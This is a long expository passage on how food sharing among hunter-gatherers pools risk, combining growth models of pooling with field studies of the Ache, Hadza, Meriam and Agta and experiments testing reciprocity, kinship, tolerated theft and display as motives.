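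If every household in a region stores food, a drought still affects them all, but it reduces how much they eat by less. Storage therefore lessens the harm from aggregate risk without converting it into idiosyncratic risk. Sharing inside a camp doesn't convert it either, since sharing averages out only individual luck.

Spreading out turns a shared risk into an idiosyncratic one only if food runs short at different times in different places. A shock that hits a whole camp becomes idiosyncratic for a type whose members live in several camps and keep moving between them, but a regional drought does only if they live in several regions. Partners elsewhere who send food, or who take in visitors and feed them, can add a further benefit by smoothing food intake.

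### When what people pool can multiply

In a related result, the physicists Peters and Adamou (2018) argue in *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation* that pooling raises long-run growth even without a concave fitness function and when all shocks are independent. This seems to contradict the account above, because by Robson's criterion independent shocks to the number of offspring carry no penalty for pooling to remove.

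Their model has *N* entities, each with a stock of living matter that reproduces itself. In a short time d*t*, a stock of size *x* changes by

d*x* = *x*(*m* d*t* + *s* d*W*),

where *m* is the average growth rate, *s* is the size of the fluctuations and d*W* is a random shock. This is geometric Brownian motion, a standard model of anything that grows by random percentages. The growth rate that an entity achieves over a long time is *m* − *s*²/2. The subtracted *s*²/2 is the cost of compounding again: a stock that rises by 10% and then falls by 10% ends 1% down, which is *s*² over two steps.

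Now let the entities pool their stocks after every step and divide them equally. Each entity's stock then changes by the average of *N* independent percentages, whose variance is *s*²/*N*, and the long-run growth rate rises to

*m* − *s*²/(2*N*).

Peters and Klein used an average growth rate of 0.05 and a variance of 0.2 in their simulations. With these values, an entity on its own shrinks at 5% per unit of time. Two that pool hold steady, and ten grow at 4%, but no group can grow faster than 5%.

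The conflict with Robson disappears if each entity is treated as a small population facing aggregate risk. Shocks are independent between entities, but each shock is common to everything one entity owns, so a stock of a thousand cells gets one draw, not a thousand. This is why an entity incurs the penalty when it is alone. Pooling gives each cell line a share in *N* separate draws. The gain is the same as from spreading out, because combining the stocks of *N* entities and dividing them equally is arithmetically the same as remixing a population over *N* regions.

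*Cooperation Evolution in Random Multiplicative Environments* (Yaari and Solomon, 2008) presents an earlier version of the model, in which each player's wealth is multiplied by one of two factors at every step. With factors of 3 and 1 at equal odds, the formula gives long-run growth of 1.732 for a lone player, 1.861 for two who pool, and a limit of 2.000 for a very large group. These figures exactly match those for people who spread out without exchanging food.

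In Yaari and Solomon's example, each player's wealth is multiplied by either 2 or 1/3 at each step. In the long run, a lone player's wealth shrinks by about 18% per step. The wealth of two players who pool shrinks by about 2%, and that of three grows by about 4%. Yaari and Solomon also consider partial sharing, in which each player's wealth moves only part of the way to the group's average. Growth comes close to the full-sharing rate well before players share everything, and larger groups need to share even less. The same averaging describes a population in which only some people move in each generation, so modest movement between places should provide much of the benefit of spreading out.

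The model therefore does not describe daily meat sharing among foragers. Meat doesn't multiply, and a family that gets twice as much today will not have twice as much from then on. Sharing it offers the smoothing gain, which requires a concave fitness function. The physicists' result suits things that multiply and suffer the same setbacks, such as a herd of livestock or the descendants of one family at one waterhole. Peters and Adamou had the origin of multicellular life in mind, and they say that the model would poorly describe populations limited by space or resources.

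In the model, if the entities' shocks have correlation *r*, the growth rate under pooling is *m* − (*s*²/2)[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*]. The term in square brackets is the variance formula with *t* set to 1. With the numbers above and a correlation of 0.5, growth never rises above zero, however many partners join.

Peters and Adamou present their result as a solution to the puzzle of why cooperation exists. Milburn and Ringsmuth (2026), in *Coordination without communication*, object to the word "cooperation". In the strong sense, cooperating means giving something up to help others when one would do better by defecting. They argue that in these models everyone's interests align and the members only have to coordinate.

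But anyone who could draw on the pool without contributing would be tempted to do so. Yaari and Solomon reply that in a group of the minimum viable size, a defector ruins the others and then himself. For larger groups, which could support a defector, they rely on competition from groups without defectors. The models show how much sharers can gain, but they don't explain why any of them keeps contributing.

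### Unequal partners

Peters and Adamou also work out when people benefit from pooling with someone who does worse. Their rule is simplest when partners differ only in their average growth rate *m* and have independent fluctuations of the same size. A group of equals then gains by admitting a newcomer whose *m* is higher than the group's current long-run growth rate.

With the numbers above, an entity on its own shrinks at 5%, so it should accept any partner whose *m* is better than −5%, even though its own is +5%. With a partner as good as itself, it holds steady, and the pair should turn away a third whose *m* is below zero. Larger groups should be choosier because they have less risk left for a newcomer to remove. Likewise, a good hunter has more reason to share with a poor one when he has few other partners.

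Real sharers also don't all share with one another. *Cooperation dynamics in the networked geometric Brownian motion* (Stojkoski, Utkovski and colleagues, 2019) puts the model on a network where each individual pools only with direct neighbours. In every connected network, resources grow faster than they do for individuals who don't pool, at a long-run rate of *m* − *s*²*q*/(2*N*), where *q* is the average of the squared holdings, each measured relative to the mean. If everyone ends up with the same amount, *q* is 1 and resources grow as fast as in a single pool. If a few well-connected individuals hold most of the resources, *q* is larger and growth slows to the rate of a pool with fewer members. In the simulations, growth was slowest in scale-free networks, where a few members have very many links and most have few. Adding links made holdings more equal in every kind of network except the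 one where everyone already had the same number of links.

A sharing network can break up if its members differ in ability. *Evolution of cooperation in networked heterogeneous fluctuating environments*, by Stojkoski, Karbevski and colleagues (2019), shows that pooling by everyone is stable only if it gives a higher growth rate than the best individual could achieve alone. Otherwise, the population can divide into separate pools with different growth rates.

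Even without differences in ability, limited contacts can produce lasting inequality. *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (Wand, Kamps and Skjold, 2024) models 4,096 agents on a grid, who face gambles that either take away 60% of their wealth or add 140% to it. An agent can pay one of its four neighbours to take over the gamble, and they make a deal when it raises the long-run growth rate of both. All agents gain from being able to insure, but clusters of rich agents and clusters of poor agents form and persist. An agent surrounded by poor neighbours has nobody who can afford to insure it. A forager camp whose partners are all poor would be in a similar position, although the model concerns wealth that people can keep and reinvest, and most foragers have little of that.

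### Pooling across ages

Some differences in how much food people produce come from age rather than luck. Children and the very old predictably bring in less than they eat. Robson and Robalino ask what division of food among ages would make a population grow fastest if people can transfer food to each other at any one time but cannot save or borrow. They find that if fertility depends on food through the same concave function at every age, the population grows fastest when people pool all their food and each person gets an equal amount.

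The proof relies on the fact that the Euler–Lotka equation weights births at each age by the proportion of people of that age in a steadily growing population. Food given to each age therefore has the same weight in the food budget as the resulting births have in the growth equation, so moving food between ages can affect growth only through the curvature of the fertility function. Because that function is concave, dividing food equally among the ages is best.

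Suppose that a person's offspring per period equal the square root of the units of food they eat, and that equal numbers of people at three ages produce 1, 5 and 9 units respectively. They average 2.08 offspring per period if they each eat what they produce, and 2.24 if they pool the food and share it equally. The gain comes from smoothing consumption across ages, since production at each age is certain.

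The assumption that one function fits every age is false for children and for women past childbearing, whose fertility food cannot raise. Robson and Robalino point to an extension by Robson and Samuelson, in which feeding people with no future fertility is still beneficial as long as they keep producing food. The result also requires a population large enough for births and deaths to average out. In a group of about 30, the number of people to feed per producer would vary by chance, and Robson and Robalino consider this variation small but possibly important.

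## How much daily food sharing evens out what people eat

Researchers need records of who ate whose food to estimate the effect of pooling in a real camp. The best-known records come from the Ache of eastern Paraguay, and *Food Sharing Among Ache Foragers* (Kaplan, Hill and colleagues, 1985) was the first detailed analysis.

### The Ache on forest treks

The data come from nine foraging trips from a mission settlement between October 1981 and May 1982. The researchers could not weigh all the food shared in a busy camp, so they recorded what people were eating and who had obtained it. In *From Forest to Reservation*, Gurven, Hill and Kaplan (2002) reanalysed the last four trips, which lasted 10 to 15 days each and involved 17 to 48 people. Their sample contains 5,609 observations of someone eating.

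Meat supplied about 78% of the calories on these treks. A man who went hunting brought back about 4 kg a day on average, but had a 40% chance of killing nothing. Families gave away 89% of their meat, 87% of their honey, 70 to 73% of their fruit, palm starch and palm hearts, and 59% of the larvae they collected. The average for all foods was 80%.

An average trip included seven families, so under equal division each family would give away six sevenths of its food, or 86%. Hunters' families kept slightly less than an equal share of their own meat. Hunters at the time generally avoided eating their own kills because the Ache believed a good hunter who did so would lose his ability.

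In the variance formula, families get back part of what they put into the pool, so giving 80% of their food to six other families corresponds to pooling about 93% of it. If the seven families' luck is independent and they divide the pool equally, sharing this much removes 85% of the variance in what a family eats, compared with 86% for complete pooling.

The real reduction was probably smaller, because Ache men caught about 60% of their game in coordinated hunts, so several families would have had good or bad luck on the same day. Families also favoured some recipients over others. A family and its two main recipients made up 30 to 75% of the families on a trip, but ate 56 to 84% of what that family produced.

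Dividing one food unequally can make diets more equal. Winterhalder (1997), in *Gifts given, gifts taken*, points out that if one forager has already gathered some food and another has none, they end up with the same amount only if they divide the meat unequally. Measurements of how a carcass is divided can therefore understate how much sharing evens out what people eat.

Kaplan and Hill also estimated, in figures quoted by Winterhalder, that sharing only honey raised people's nutritional status by 20%, sharing only meat by 40%, and sharing all food by 80%. These estimates depend on what people would have done without sharing. Gurven and colleagues found that families kept about 1,500 to 2,000 calories of a food other than meat whether they brought home a small package or one of 20,000 calories, and concluded that people often collected plant foods intending to give them away. A family that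 could not expect anything in return would probably have gathered less of one food and more of others, so comparing actual diets with what families would have eaten had they kept the same harvest to themselves may exaggerate the benefit.

Some of the benefit among the Ache also came from good hunters with few children regularly feeding larger families, which would even out diets even if every hunter's catch were perfectly predictable. According to Winterhalder's summary, how much shared food a family ate depended more on its number of dependants than on how much it produced.

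Sharing on treks may also exaggerate Ache generosity, because treks brought together people who were already inclined to share. In *Why Do Foragers Share*, Gurven and colleagues (2004) found that the trekking groups did not represent the wider population, and that people who shared with each other at the settlement were more likely to go on treks together.

### A much rarer catch

Hadza hunters get a large animal on about 4% of trips, so there is much more variation for pooling to reduce than among the Ache. We can compare the two groups using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If every successful day brings the same amount of meat, a hunter who succeeds with probability *p* has a coefficient of √((1 − *p*)/*p*). This is 0.82 for an Ache hunter who succeeds on 60% of days and 4.9 for a Hadza hunter who succeeds on 4%.

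If eight Hadza hunters have independent luck and pool everything, the coefficient of variation falls to 1.7. Their supply of large game is still twice as variable from day to day as that of one Ache hunter who shares with nobody, and 36 Hadza hunters would have to pool their catch to match him. Seven Ache hunters with independent luck would all fail on about one day in 600. Eight Hadza hunters would go a whole week without a large animal about one time in ten.

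This is partly because their prey differed in size. Ache prey included armadillos and monkeys, and packages of meat averaged 5.8 kg, whereas the average Hadza carcass held 75 kg. Hadza men would presumably have succeeded more often if they had pursued smaller animals.

Sharing evens out what the Hadza eat much more over a month than over a day. A lone hunter who makes 30 independent trips has a 29% chance of getting no large animal, and the coefficient of variation for his monthly total is 0.89, compared with 0.32 for eight hunters who pool their meat. The whole camp has meat on some days and none on others, but each family can expect a reasonable amount over the month. These figures assume that each trip succeeds or fails independently of the others, which the 43-day gap in 1986 makes doubtful.

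### Changing the diet or pooling the catch

People could also try to reduce risk by choosing different foods. In 1986 Winterhalder used a computer simulation to compare this option with sharing. His simulated forager comes across various foods and decides which to pursue. For each possible diet, the program repeatedly drew random values for how often the forager met each food and the effort needed to pursue it, then calculated the mean and standard deviation of the forager's efficiency in obtaining food.

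The safest diet is the one most likely to keep intake above a minimum requirement. If intake follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), this is the diet with the highest value of

(mean intake − minimum requirement) / standard deviation.

In most circumstances, the safest diet was the same as the most productive one or included slightly more kinds of food. Even so, in one simulation the safest diet left the forager below the minimum in 10% of foraging intervals.

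Winterhalder then calculated how much pooling would help, using a model that the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey had developed to study why farmers scatter their fields. The model used the variance of a lone forager's daily harvest, the number of foragers who pool and the average correlation between their harvests. Pooling was highly effective unless harvests were strongly correlated, and groups of six to eight producers got most of the benefit.

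Kelly (2013), in *The Lifeways of Hunter-Gatherers*, reports that when harvests are uncorrelated, the coefficient of variation is about 0.12 for eight foragers and 0.08 for twenty. These figures agree with the variance formula. If a lone forager's coefficient is 0.34, dividing it by the square root of the group's size gives 0.120 for eight and 0.076 for twenty.

The formula also gives the coefficients for correlated harvests, and we can use it to calculate how pooling would change the 10% chance of a shortfall. The last column assumes that intake is normally distributed and that everyone pools all their food.

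| Correlation between harvests | Coefficient for eight foragers | Coefficient for twenty | Coefficient for a very large group | Chance that eight foragers fall short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 1.0% |
| 0.4 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 3.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 7.9% |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 10% |

Eight foragers with uncorrelated harvests have a steadier diet than any number of foragers whose harvests have a correlation of 0.2. Finding partners whose luck is different can therefore matter more than finding extra partners. (Kelly describes zero correlation as one forager doing very well when another does poorly, but that would be a negative correlation.)

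Whether eight is enough to get "most" of the benefit depends on the measure. With independent harvests, pooling among eight removes 88% of the variance but only 65% of the standard deviation, and going from eight to twenty reduces the remaining standard deviation by more than a third. Winterhalder's simulated forager, with a coefficient of variation of 0.34, also starts with a far steadier supply than a Hadza hunter after big game. Eight Hadza hunters who pool therefore still have a much less secure supply than eight simulated foragers, even though the proportional reduction is the same.

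Kelly uses the simulation to explain why nomadic foragers often live in groups of about 25. Such a group has seven or eight full-time foragers, once children, the old and the sick are excluded. More foragers would make the diet only slightly steadier, but they would use up the food around camp faster and have to move more often. This is plausible, but group sizes vary a lot. In Kelly's table, Hill Pandaram groups in India have 6 to 21 people, and Pumé groups in Venezuela average 61.

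Sharing can also increase the total amount of food. Winterhalder notes that when the group manages risk, its members can choose the most productive ways of foraging. He gives the example of the Kubo of New Guinea, whose hunters specialise in particular prey and places but share their catch throughout the community. Hill and colleagues (1987) suggest that foragers in bands that share extensively may not need to change their foraging to avoid days without food. Some of the value of sharing therefore comes from a larger average harvest, which the variance formula leaves out.

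Some foragers do not pool food across the whole camp. According to Kelly, the Inujjuamiut, Inuit hunters on the south-eastern coast of Hudson Bay, do not appear to pool the catches of all their hunting parties, except perhaps for seals taken at breathing holes.

### Why people share meat more widely than plants

The Ache shared meat and honey more than other foods, which is a common pattern. Jaeggi and Gurven (2013), in *Natural Cooperators*, explain it by three features that tend to occur together. Large animals provide more than one family needs, each extra portion is worth less to a family that has already eaten, and on any given day some families have meat while others have none. Under these conditions, a family can give meat away with little loss and help others a great deal. But when everyone has been digging up the same roots all day, giving some to a neighbour does neither family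 much good.

Large animals are usually hard to catch, so it is difficult to tell whether people share them because of their size or because of their unpredictability. Gurven and colleagues tried to separate the effects of food type and package size statistically, using just over 500 food distributions from the Ache treks. For packages of the same weight, families gave away 42 percentage points more of their meat than of collected foods such as fruit and larvae, and 23 points more of their honey. Each extra kilogram raised the share given away by only 0.8 points. Hunters also gave away as large a proportion of a small animal as of a large one.

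Size therefore cannot be the whole explanation, but the difference between meat and plants isn't a direct measure of unpredictability either, because meat has different nutrients, men obtain most of it, and the Ache had a special rule about eating one's own kill. A more direct clue is that families gave away 2.7 points less of a food for each additional item of the same kind that people brought into camp that day. We would expect this if people give mainly to those who have none. However, the whole analysis accounts for only 30% of the variation in how much families gave.

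Domestic animals help separate the effect of a food's size from the effect of luck in obtaining it, because owners can choose when to slaughter them. Gurven and colleagues recorded 380 food distributions on 55 days in 1998 at Arroyo Bandera, a permanent Ache settlement. One 110 kg cow was shared with 19 other families, and one 65 kg donkey with 16. Nine chickens were shared with an average of 1.8 other families each. The cow and the donkey are single cases, but across all foods at the settlement, each extra 5 kg meant about one more family received a share. Larger foods are apparently shared more widely even when the supply is predictable.

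Type of food still affected sharing at the settlement. For packages of the same size, the percentage that families gave away was about 24 points higher for forest meat than for crops. The Ache results suggest that both package size and food type affect sharing, but they do not show how much of the effect of type comes from unpredictability.

Sharing may also influence which foods people pursue. *Showing off* (Hawkes, 1991) analyses Ache foraging and suggests a causal link between the wide sharing of game and the fact that men hunt while women do not. If men hunt partly because other people will eat the meat, then wide sharing is both a cause of the unpredictable supply and a response to it.

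Comparing whole societies gives less support to an ecological explanation. In *Quantifying the relationship between food sharing practices and socio-ecological variables*, Ahedo, Caro and colleagues (2019) studied 22 small-scale societies, 18 in the Americas and four in Siberia. They found that differences in environment, location and economy could not by themselves explain differences in how the societies shared food.

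This does not contradict the Ache results, because Ahedo and colleagues compared the steps people follow when they share, not the amounts they give. Two societies could even out their diets equally well with different customs. The study's data also come from different periods. For the Inupiat of Barrow, Alaska, the fieldwork on sharing dates from 1984 to 2000, but the environmental and economic data describe 1880. The study is still a good reason not to assume that every sharing rule is an adaptation to local risk.

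### Clusters within a camp

Families in a camp or settlement do not necessarily pool their food as one group. At Arroyo Bandera, which had 117 residents in 23 households, families gave away 87% of their food on average, slightly more than on the treks. But a typical item reached only 2.1 other families, or 9% of those at the settlement, compared with 2.6 families, or 41% of the rest of the band, on the treks. A family and its two main recipients were 13% of the families at the settlement but received 64% of what that family produced. During about four months of sampling, no food passed in a third of the 552 possible pairings of a giving family with a receiving one.

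The settlement's layout probably contributed to this. Houses there were about 100 m apart on average, while families on treks slept around a few fires within a circle only several metres across. Sharing also had less daily luck to even out, because crops supplied about 80% of the calories at the settlement and people usually harvested them as needed.

Mobile foragers share food in smaller clusters too. Dyble and colleagues (2016) studied food-sharing networks among the Agta of the Philippines and the Mbendjele of the Congo, and found clusters of three or four households within the wider camp. By the variance formula, if four households with independent luck pool all their food, the variance in what each eats falls to a quarter of its original value. If four such clusters each put half their food into a camp-wide pool, the variance falls to 11% of the original, compared with 6% if all 16 households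 pooled everything. Pooling half the food across the camp therefore achieves most of the further reduction that full pooling would.

Members of a cluster who forage together will tend to fail at the same time, which makes exchange with the rest of the camp more important. A pool that includes everyone would give the steadiest diet, but it might also be the hardest to maintain. Gurven and Jaeggi suggest that families in a large settlement may prefer to cooperate in small groups because it is hard to monitor many partners, some of whom may take food without contributing.

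### When someone cannot work

Illness and injury differ from an unlucky day because they cause a run of bad days, with no good days in between to make up for them. An Ache hunter with a 60% chance of success each day, independent of other days, gets a fairly steady amount of meat over a month, with a coefficient of variation of only 0.15. If he breaks a leg, he gets none for the whole month, and his family needs help from people who can still forage.

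Pooling can provide this help while taking only a modest amount from each contributor. If eight hunters bring in the same amount on average and one can't hunt, everyone's supply of meat falls by an eighth, instead of one family losing all of its supply. If each is unable to hunt 10% of the time, independently of the others, three or more will be unable to hunt at once about 4% of the time. The sick or injured also need to receive their share even if they can't come and ask for it. Winterhalder reports that the Ache often saved food for people who were absent when others divided it up.

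Gurven and Jaeggi suggest that this kind of insurance may explain some hunters' generosity. It would look very one-sided in a short study, because a hunter might give away more than he receives for years and then get help in return during a single bad month. Observations from four treks of 10 to 15 days would very likely have missed such a month.

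## Why people share: insurance, kinship, pressure and display

Even if sharing reduces risk, people may share for other reasons. An Ache hunter might have given his meat away to repay a neighbour, to help his sister, to impress the camp or to stop people pestering him. His neighbours would have had an equally steady diet in every case, so we can't tell from diets alone why sharing lasts.

People's motives for sharing affect how far others can rely on their help. A hunter who gives in the hope of getting something back has little reason to feed a man who will never hunt again, whereas one who gives under pressure will feed anyone who keeps asking.

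### Four reasons to give food away

In the earlier example, expected offspring equal the square root of food eaten. If a lucky forager with 9 units gives one unit to another who has only 1, the giver loses 0.17 expected offspring and the recipient gains 0.41. The four main explanations of sharing differ in what makes up for the giver's loss.

Under reciprocity, he expects the same help when their luck reverses. Let *w* be the chance that he gets that help. He should keep giving until the last morsel is worth as much to him as *w* times what it is worth to the other person. He gives 4 units if he is certain of a return, 1 unit if *w* is one half, and nothing if *w* is below one third.

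Kin selection follows the same arithmetic, with relatedness in place of *w*. By Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping relatives can spread if the recipient's benefit, multiplied by the relatedness between giver and recipient, exceeds the giver's loss. Relatedness is one half for full siblings and one eighth for first cousins, so in this example the giver gives a sibling 1 unit and a cousin nothing. A hungrier cousin would get something, but kin selection alone would produce equal shares only between identical twins.

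Tolerated theft, a term Blurton Jones introduced in 1984, requires neither repayment nor kinship. The next unit of food is worth more to the hungry person than to the owner, so the hungry person will fight harder for it, and the owner does better to let it go. If the two are equally strong, the owner keeps giving up food until each has 5 units. Full pooling would produce the same division, although neither person was trying to insure anyone. Demand sharing, in which people ask for food and custom obliges the owner to hand it over, has much the same effect.

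When food sharing is a display, the giver gains social benefits rather than food. A man who often kills large animals and feeds the camp shows that he is skilled or generous, and others may then choose him as a husband, ally or neighbour. They can trust the signal because a poor hunter could not feed the camp as often without ruinous effort.

| Explanation | A prediction that separates it from the others | Who might go without |
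|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Households get more from the households they give to | People who can't repay, or who will soon leave |
| Kin selection | Among people in equal need, close relatives get more even if they never give anything back | People with few relatives in camp |
| Tolerated theft or demand sharing | People take from whoever has most, and the producer can't choose who gets it | People too weak, shy or far away to ask |
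| Costly display | Able producers pursue difficult, widely shared food even when other food would feed their families better | Anyone, if producers gain nothing from being generous |

Insurance, kinship, pressure and display can each explain why people share large animals more widely than roots, so that pattern does not help us choose between them. Smith, Dyble and colleagues (2016), in *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation*, suggest looking at who controls the food. A producer can favour relatives or people who repay him only if he can choose the recipients, but under demand sharing the recipients decide.

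### Who controls a Hadza carcass

Hawkes, O'Connell and Blurton Jones (2001), in *Hadza meat sharing*, tested a simple version of the insurance argument, in which a successful hunter gives up meat today in exchange for shares of other men's later kills. The sharing they observed did not fit this version. They also found that Hadza hunters appear to have little control over who eats their kills. A hunter in that position can't enforce the bargain by refusing meat to those who never provide any. The camp could still have had most of the benefits of insurance, since pooling steadies the supply of meat whoever distributes it.

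An experimental game also suggests that a preference for equality does not by itself explain why the Hadza divide food equally. According to Washington State University's *Study tests notions of sharing among hunter-gatherers*, Hadza players rarely shared equally when they could keep more, and often took everything. We would expect this if people share meat mainly because others are there to claim it, though they may also treat a researcher's stakes differently from a carcass.

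If a hunter can't expect meat in return, he needs some other reason to hunt large animals. Hawkes and her colleagues propose that he may be trying to improve his status as a desirable neighbour. Jaeggi and Gurven set out the case for the older view that men hunt largely to feed their families. They point out that in many societies custom favours the hunter's family even when he does not distribute the meat himself. Women also share what they produce with men, so a man who specialises in an unreliable food does not leave his family dependent on it. Good hunters marry earlier and have more reproductive success within their marriages.

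Jaeggi and Gurven also cite interviews in which Ache and Hadza men chose between two imaginary foraging groups, one with better hunters but few unmarried women and the other with poor hunters but many unmarried women. Most men chose the better hunters. Among the Ache, the only men who preferred the other group were unmarried, or older and without dependent children. This is good evidence that most men do not hunt to attract new mates. It is weaker evidence about the desirable-neighbour idea, because a man who lives among good hunters will eat their meat whatever his own reasons for hunting.

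### The Meriam test

The most detailed test of the insurance motive comes from Mer, an island of 3 km² in the Torres Strait, north of Australia. About 430 people live there and on two neighbouring islands, in about 84 households. They net sardines, collect shellfish, fish with lines and spears, and catch green turtles. Bliege Bird, Bird and colleagues (2002), in *Risk and reciprocity in Meriam food sharing*, recorded what happened to 363 harvests. Households kept the whole harvest in 44% of cases, gave it all away in 25% and divided it in 31%.

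If people share to insure themselves, they should share food from less reliable activities more often. Some of the results fit. Trolling from boats failed on 54% of trips, and people shared 85% of the catches. Netting sardines never failed, and they shared only 5%. But spearfishing failed half the time and people shared only 30% of the catches, while collecting shellfish on the reef flat never failed and they shared 36%.

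Part of the explanation is that spearfishers seldom caught enough to share. Their trips averaged about 400 kcal, compared with almost 2,000 for the reef flat. When Bliege Bird and colleagues analysed harvest size and failure rate together, leaving out turtles, sharing had a partial correlation of 0.35 with harvest size and 0.16 with failure rate. Failure rate mattered on the beach but had no significant effect on the reef. On the beach, the odds that people would share a catch were 38 times higher for large-hook fishing, which failed half the time, than for a sardine harvest of the same size.

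Reciprocity explained the sharing less well. The researchers tracked nearly every turtle that people brought in over a year. Outside feasts, turtle meat passed between 118 pairs of households, and in 106 of these pairs it went in only one direction. Households that gave away a larger proportion of their turtle did not receive more. In a smaller sample of eight households, the five that never shared turtle received about 300 kcal of fish a day from others, while the three that did received about 60 kcal.

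Short records can make balanced partnerships look one-sided. Suppose that two households each give the other some turtle at random, about once every five years. Of the pairs with any gift in a given year, 90% would show gifts in only one direction, almost exactly the observed figure. But a household can hardly rely on a partner who helps it once every five years. Bliege Bird and colleagues add that people would struggle to keep track of such slow exchanges, and that a partner might die or move away before repaying. They also compared what each household gave to everyone with what it received from everyone, which should be less sensitive to gaps in the record. After they excluded a household that had hosted a huge three-day feast, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant.

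People may instead repay food with something else, such as help during sickness or injury. Jaeggi and Gurven report that such help substantially lowers death rates among foragers. The turtle records rule out a simple exchange of turtle for turtle, but they contain only turtle, so they can't rule out repayment in other forms.

The Meriam got about 630 kcal per person per day from wild food and bought most of the rest of their food from shops, and government payments gave every household some cash. A bad week's fishing would not have left anyone starving, so they had less reason to insure against it than the Ache or Hadza did. The study is therefore strong evidence that people can keep sharing without an insurance motive, but weak evidence that foragers who depend on wild food lack one.

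The Meriam distinguish sharing from exchange. Their principles of good conduct, *debe tonar* or "the good way", require people to give food without expecting any back. They use the same word, greedy, for someone who gives in hope of a return and someone who does not give at all. Yet they expect prompt repayment in markets, at work parties and when they lend boats or tools. So they understand reciprocity, but consider it improper for food that one household takes to another.

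Bliege Bird and colleagues suggest that display may explain some of the sharing that insurance does not. Spearfishing brings status, and skilled spearfishers fail less often than other people, which makes a good catch a plausible signal of skill. But people rarely share the catch, so they can evidently gain status by being seen to succeed, without sharing the food.

### Giving to those who give

Elsewhere, anthropologists have found more reciprocity. Bliege Bird and colleagues cite a study by Hames (2000) of the Yanomamö, who farm and hunt in the Amazon. Households that gave more food to a particular household also tended to receive more from it. Hames expected people in larger villages to share with a smaller proportion of households, because many partners are harder to monitor. He found this for every kind of food except game.

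Gurven and his co-workers found that how well reciprocity explains sharing could depend on the food. Among the settled Ache, it explained the sharing of crops and other foods from outside the forest better than the sharing of game. Among the Hiwi, foragers in Venezuela, they found the opposite. A theory that ties reciprocity to unpredictable food would predict the Hiwi result but not the Ache one.

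Giving and receiving can also be correlated without reciprocity. People who live close together have more chances to take food from each other, so two neighbours might end up with a balanced record even if neither intended to repay the other. Relatives pose a similar problem, because they often live near each other and exchange food in both directions. Allen-Arave, Gurven and Hill (2008) concluded that reciprocity, rather than kin selection, maintained the sharing between relatives on an Ache reservation. These causes are hard to separate with field records alone, which is one reason to try an experiment.

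### Foraging in a virtual world

Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues (2012), in *Risk and the Evolution of Human Exchange*, used a computer game to test whether people begin sharing in response to risk. According to Kurzban (2012), in *Risk & Sharing*, the players were students at Chapman University in California. In each round, each player chose one of two patches to search for food. One patch gave a low but almost certain return, while the other gave a return that was higher on average but varied greatly.

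Players then put the food into their own pots or gave it to someone else. A pot held at most 18 units, and the experimenters paid players for what was in it. Players could chat when their figures were close together, but they could not enforce promises or steal.

Players hardly shared after visiting the safe patch. Among those who used the risky patch, sharing started low and rose sharply over the session. They remembered who had given to them and preferred to give to those people. Players could not steal in the game, so Kaplan and colleagues could rule out theft as the cause of the sharing.

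That experiment, however, did not allow theft, so it could not show whether players would choose reciprocity over theft. In *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange*, Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues (2018) let players try to take food from one another. The owner could resist, at some loss to both sides. Many players began by taking food but over time moved to voluntary, reciprocal giving, which the instructions had not suggested. This is better evidence for reciprocity than the earlier result because players adopted it after trying theft.

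The 2012 comparison does not completely isolate risk. The risky patch also had a higher average return, so its users had more food to give. Players with a large haul also lost little by giving, because the limit on the pot kept them from using all of it. The game is realistic in this respect, since a big carcass combines the same features, but it doesn't show how much players would have shared if the two patches had differed only in risk.

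The students had grown up with promises, trade and favours among friends, so they did not have to invent reciprocity from nothing. Kurzban was struck by how quickly sharing developed in separate groups, but that speed may not mean that sharing can develop without a long history of trial and error. The students were also playing for money and did not have hungry relatives to feed.

Howe, Murphy and colleagues (2016), in *Indirect Reciprocity, Resource Sharing, and Environmental Risk*, ran a field experiment with people who live partly by fishing, hunting and gathering in villages on the Kamchatka Peninsula in Siberia. In a game about contributing to a common fund, each player faced independent risks and could choose to share. The results fitted indirect reciprocity, in which people help those with a good reputation and third parties later help the helpers. They also fitted a local norm of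 helping the needy. Independent risk can therefore encourage sharing outside a university, but not necessarily through the paired exchanges that the students developed.

The experiments show that people can use reciprocity as insurance when their luck is independent and they expect to meet again, but not that foragers' sharing began this way. Real campmates may not keep meeting for long, because people move.

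### Stable camps and changing camps

Smith and colleagues tested whether this matters among the Agta of the Philippines. Over a total of 103 days in six camps, they asked households at the end of each day whom they had given food to and whom they had received it from. They estimated the correlation between how often one household gave to another and how often the other gave back. The correlation was between 0.80 and 0.98 in three camps, and statistically significant. In the other three it was between 0.38 and 0.53, and not significant.

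The researchers also measured how much each camp's membership changed between visits, on a scale from 0 (complete change) to 1 (no change). The average was 0.57 in the three reciprocal camps and 0.28 in the others. We would expect reciprocity to be more common in stable camps, because a partner who is likely to leave is less likely to return what they were given.

However, this pattern comes from only six camps, and it has exceptions. One of the camps without significant reciprocity scored 0.51 for stability, higher than one of the reciprocal camps at 0.38. Camp size separates the two groups better, since the reciprocal camps had 13, 14 and 23 families and the others had 6, 9 and 10. A larger camp contains many more pairs of households, which makes reciprocity easier to detect even if it is no stronger. The estimates for the small camps are so imprecise that those camps may well have had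 some reciprocity too.

To get a larger sample, Smith and colleagues played two games with 290 adults in 18 camps. In the Sharing Game, each person received tokens worth a small cup of rice apiece and divided them among photographs of themselves and up to ten campmates. In the Taking Game, the campmates' photographs started with one or two tokens each, and the player could get rice only by taking those tokens. On average, people kept 63% of the rice in the Sharing Game and took 65% in the Taking Game.

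The researchers had measured stability in 11 of these camps. Their model predicts that people in the most stable camp would give away about 45 percentage points more of their rice than people in the least stable one. People in stable camps also took less. Camp size made no significant difference in either game, which partly addresses the concern about the six camps.

Players also chose different people in the two games. When players gave, the odds that someone received rice were about 1.5 times higher if that person had also given to the player, and 3.8 times higher for close relatives than for unrelated people. When players took, neither kinship nor reciprocity mattered. The odds of taking from a person with two tokens were almost 11 times those for a person with one, and players took somewhat more from near neighbours.

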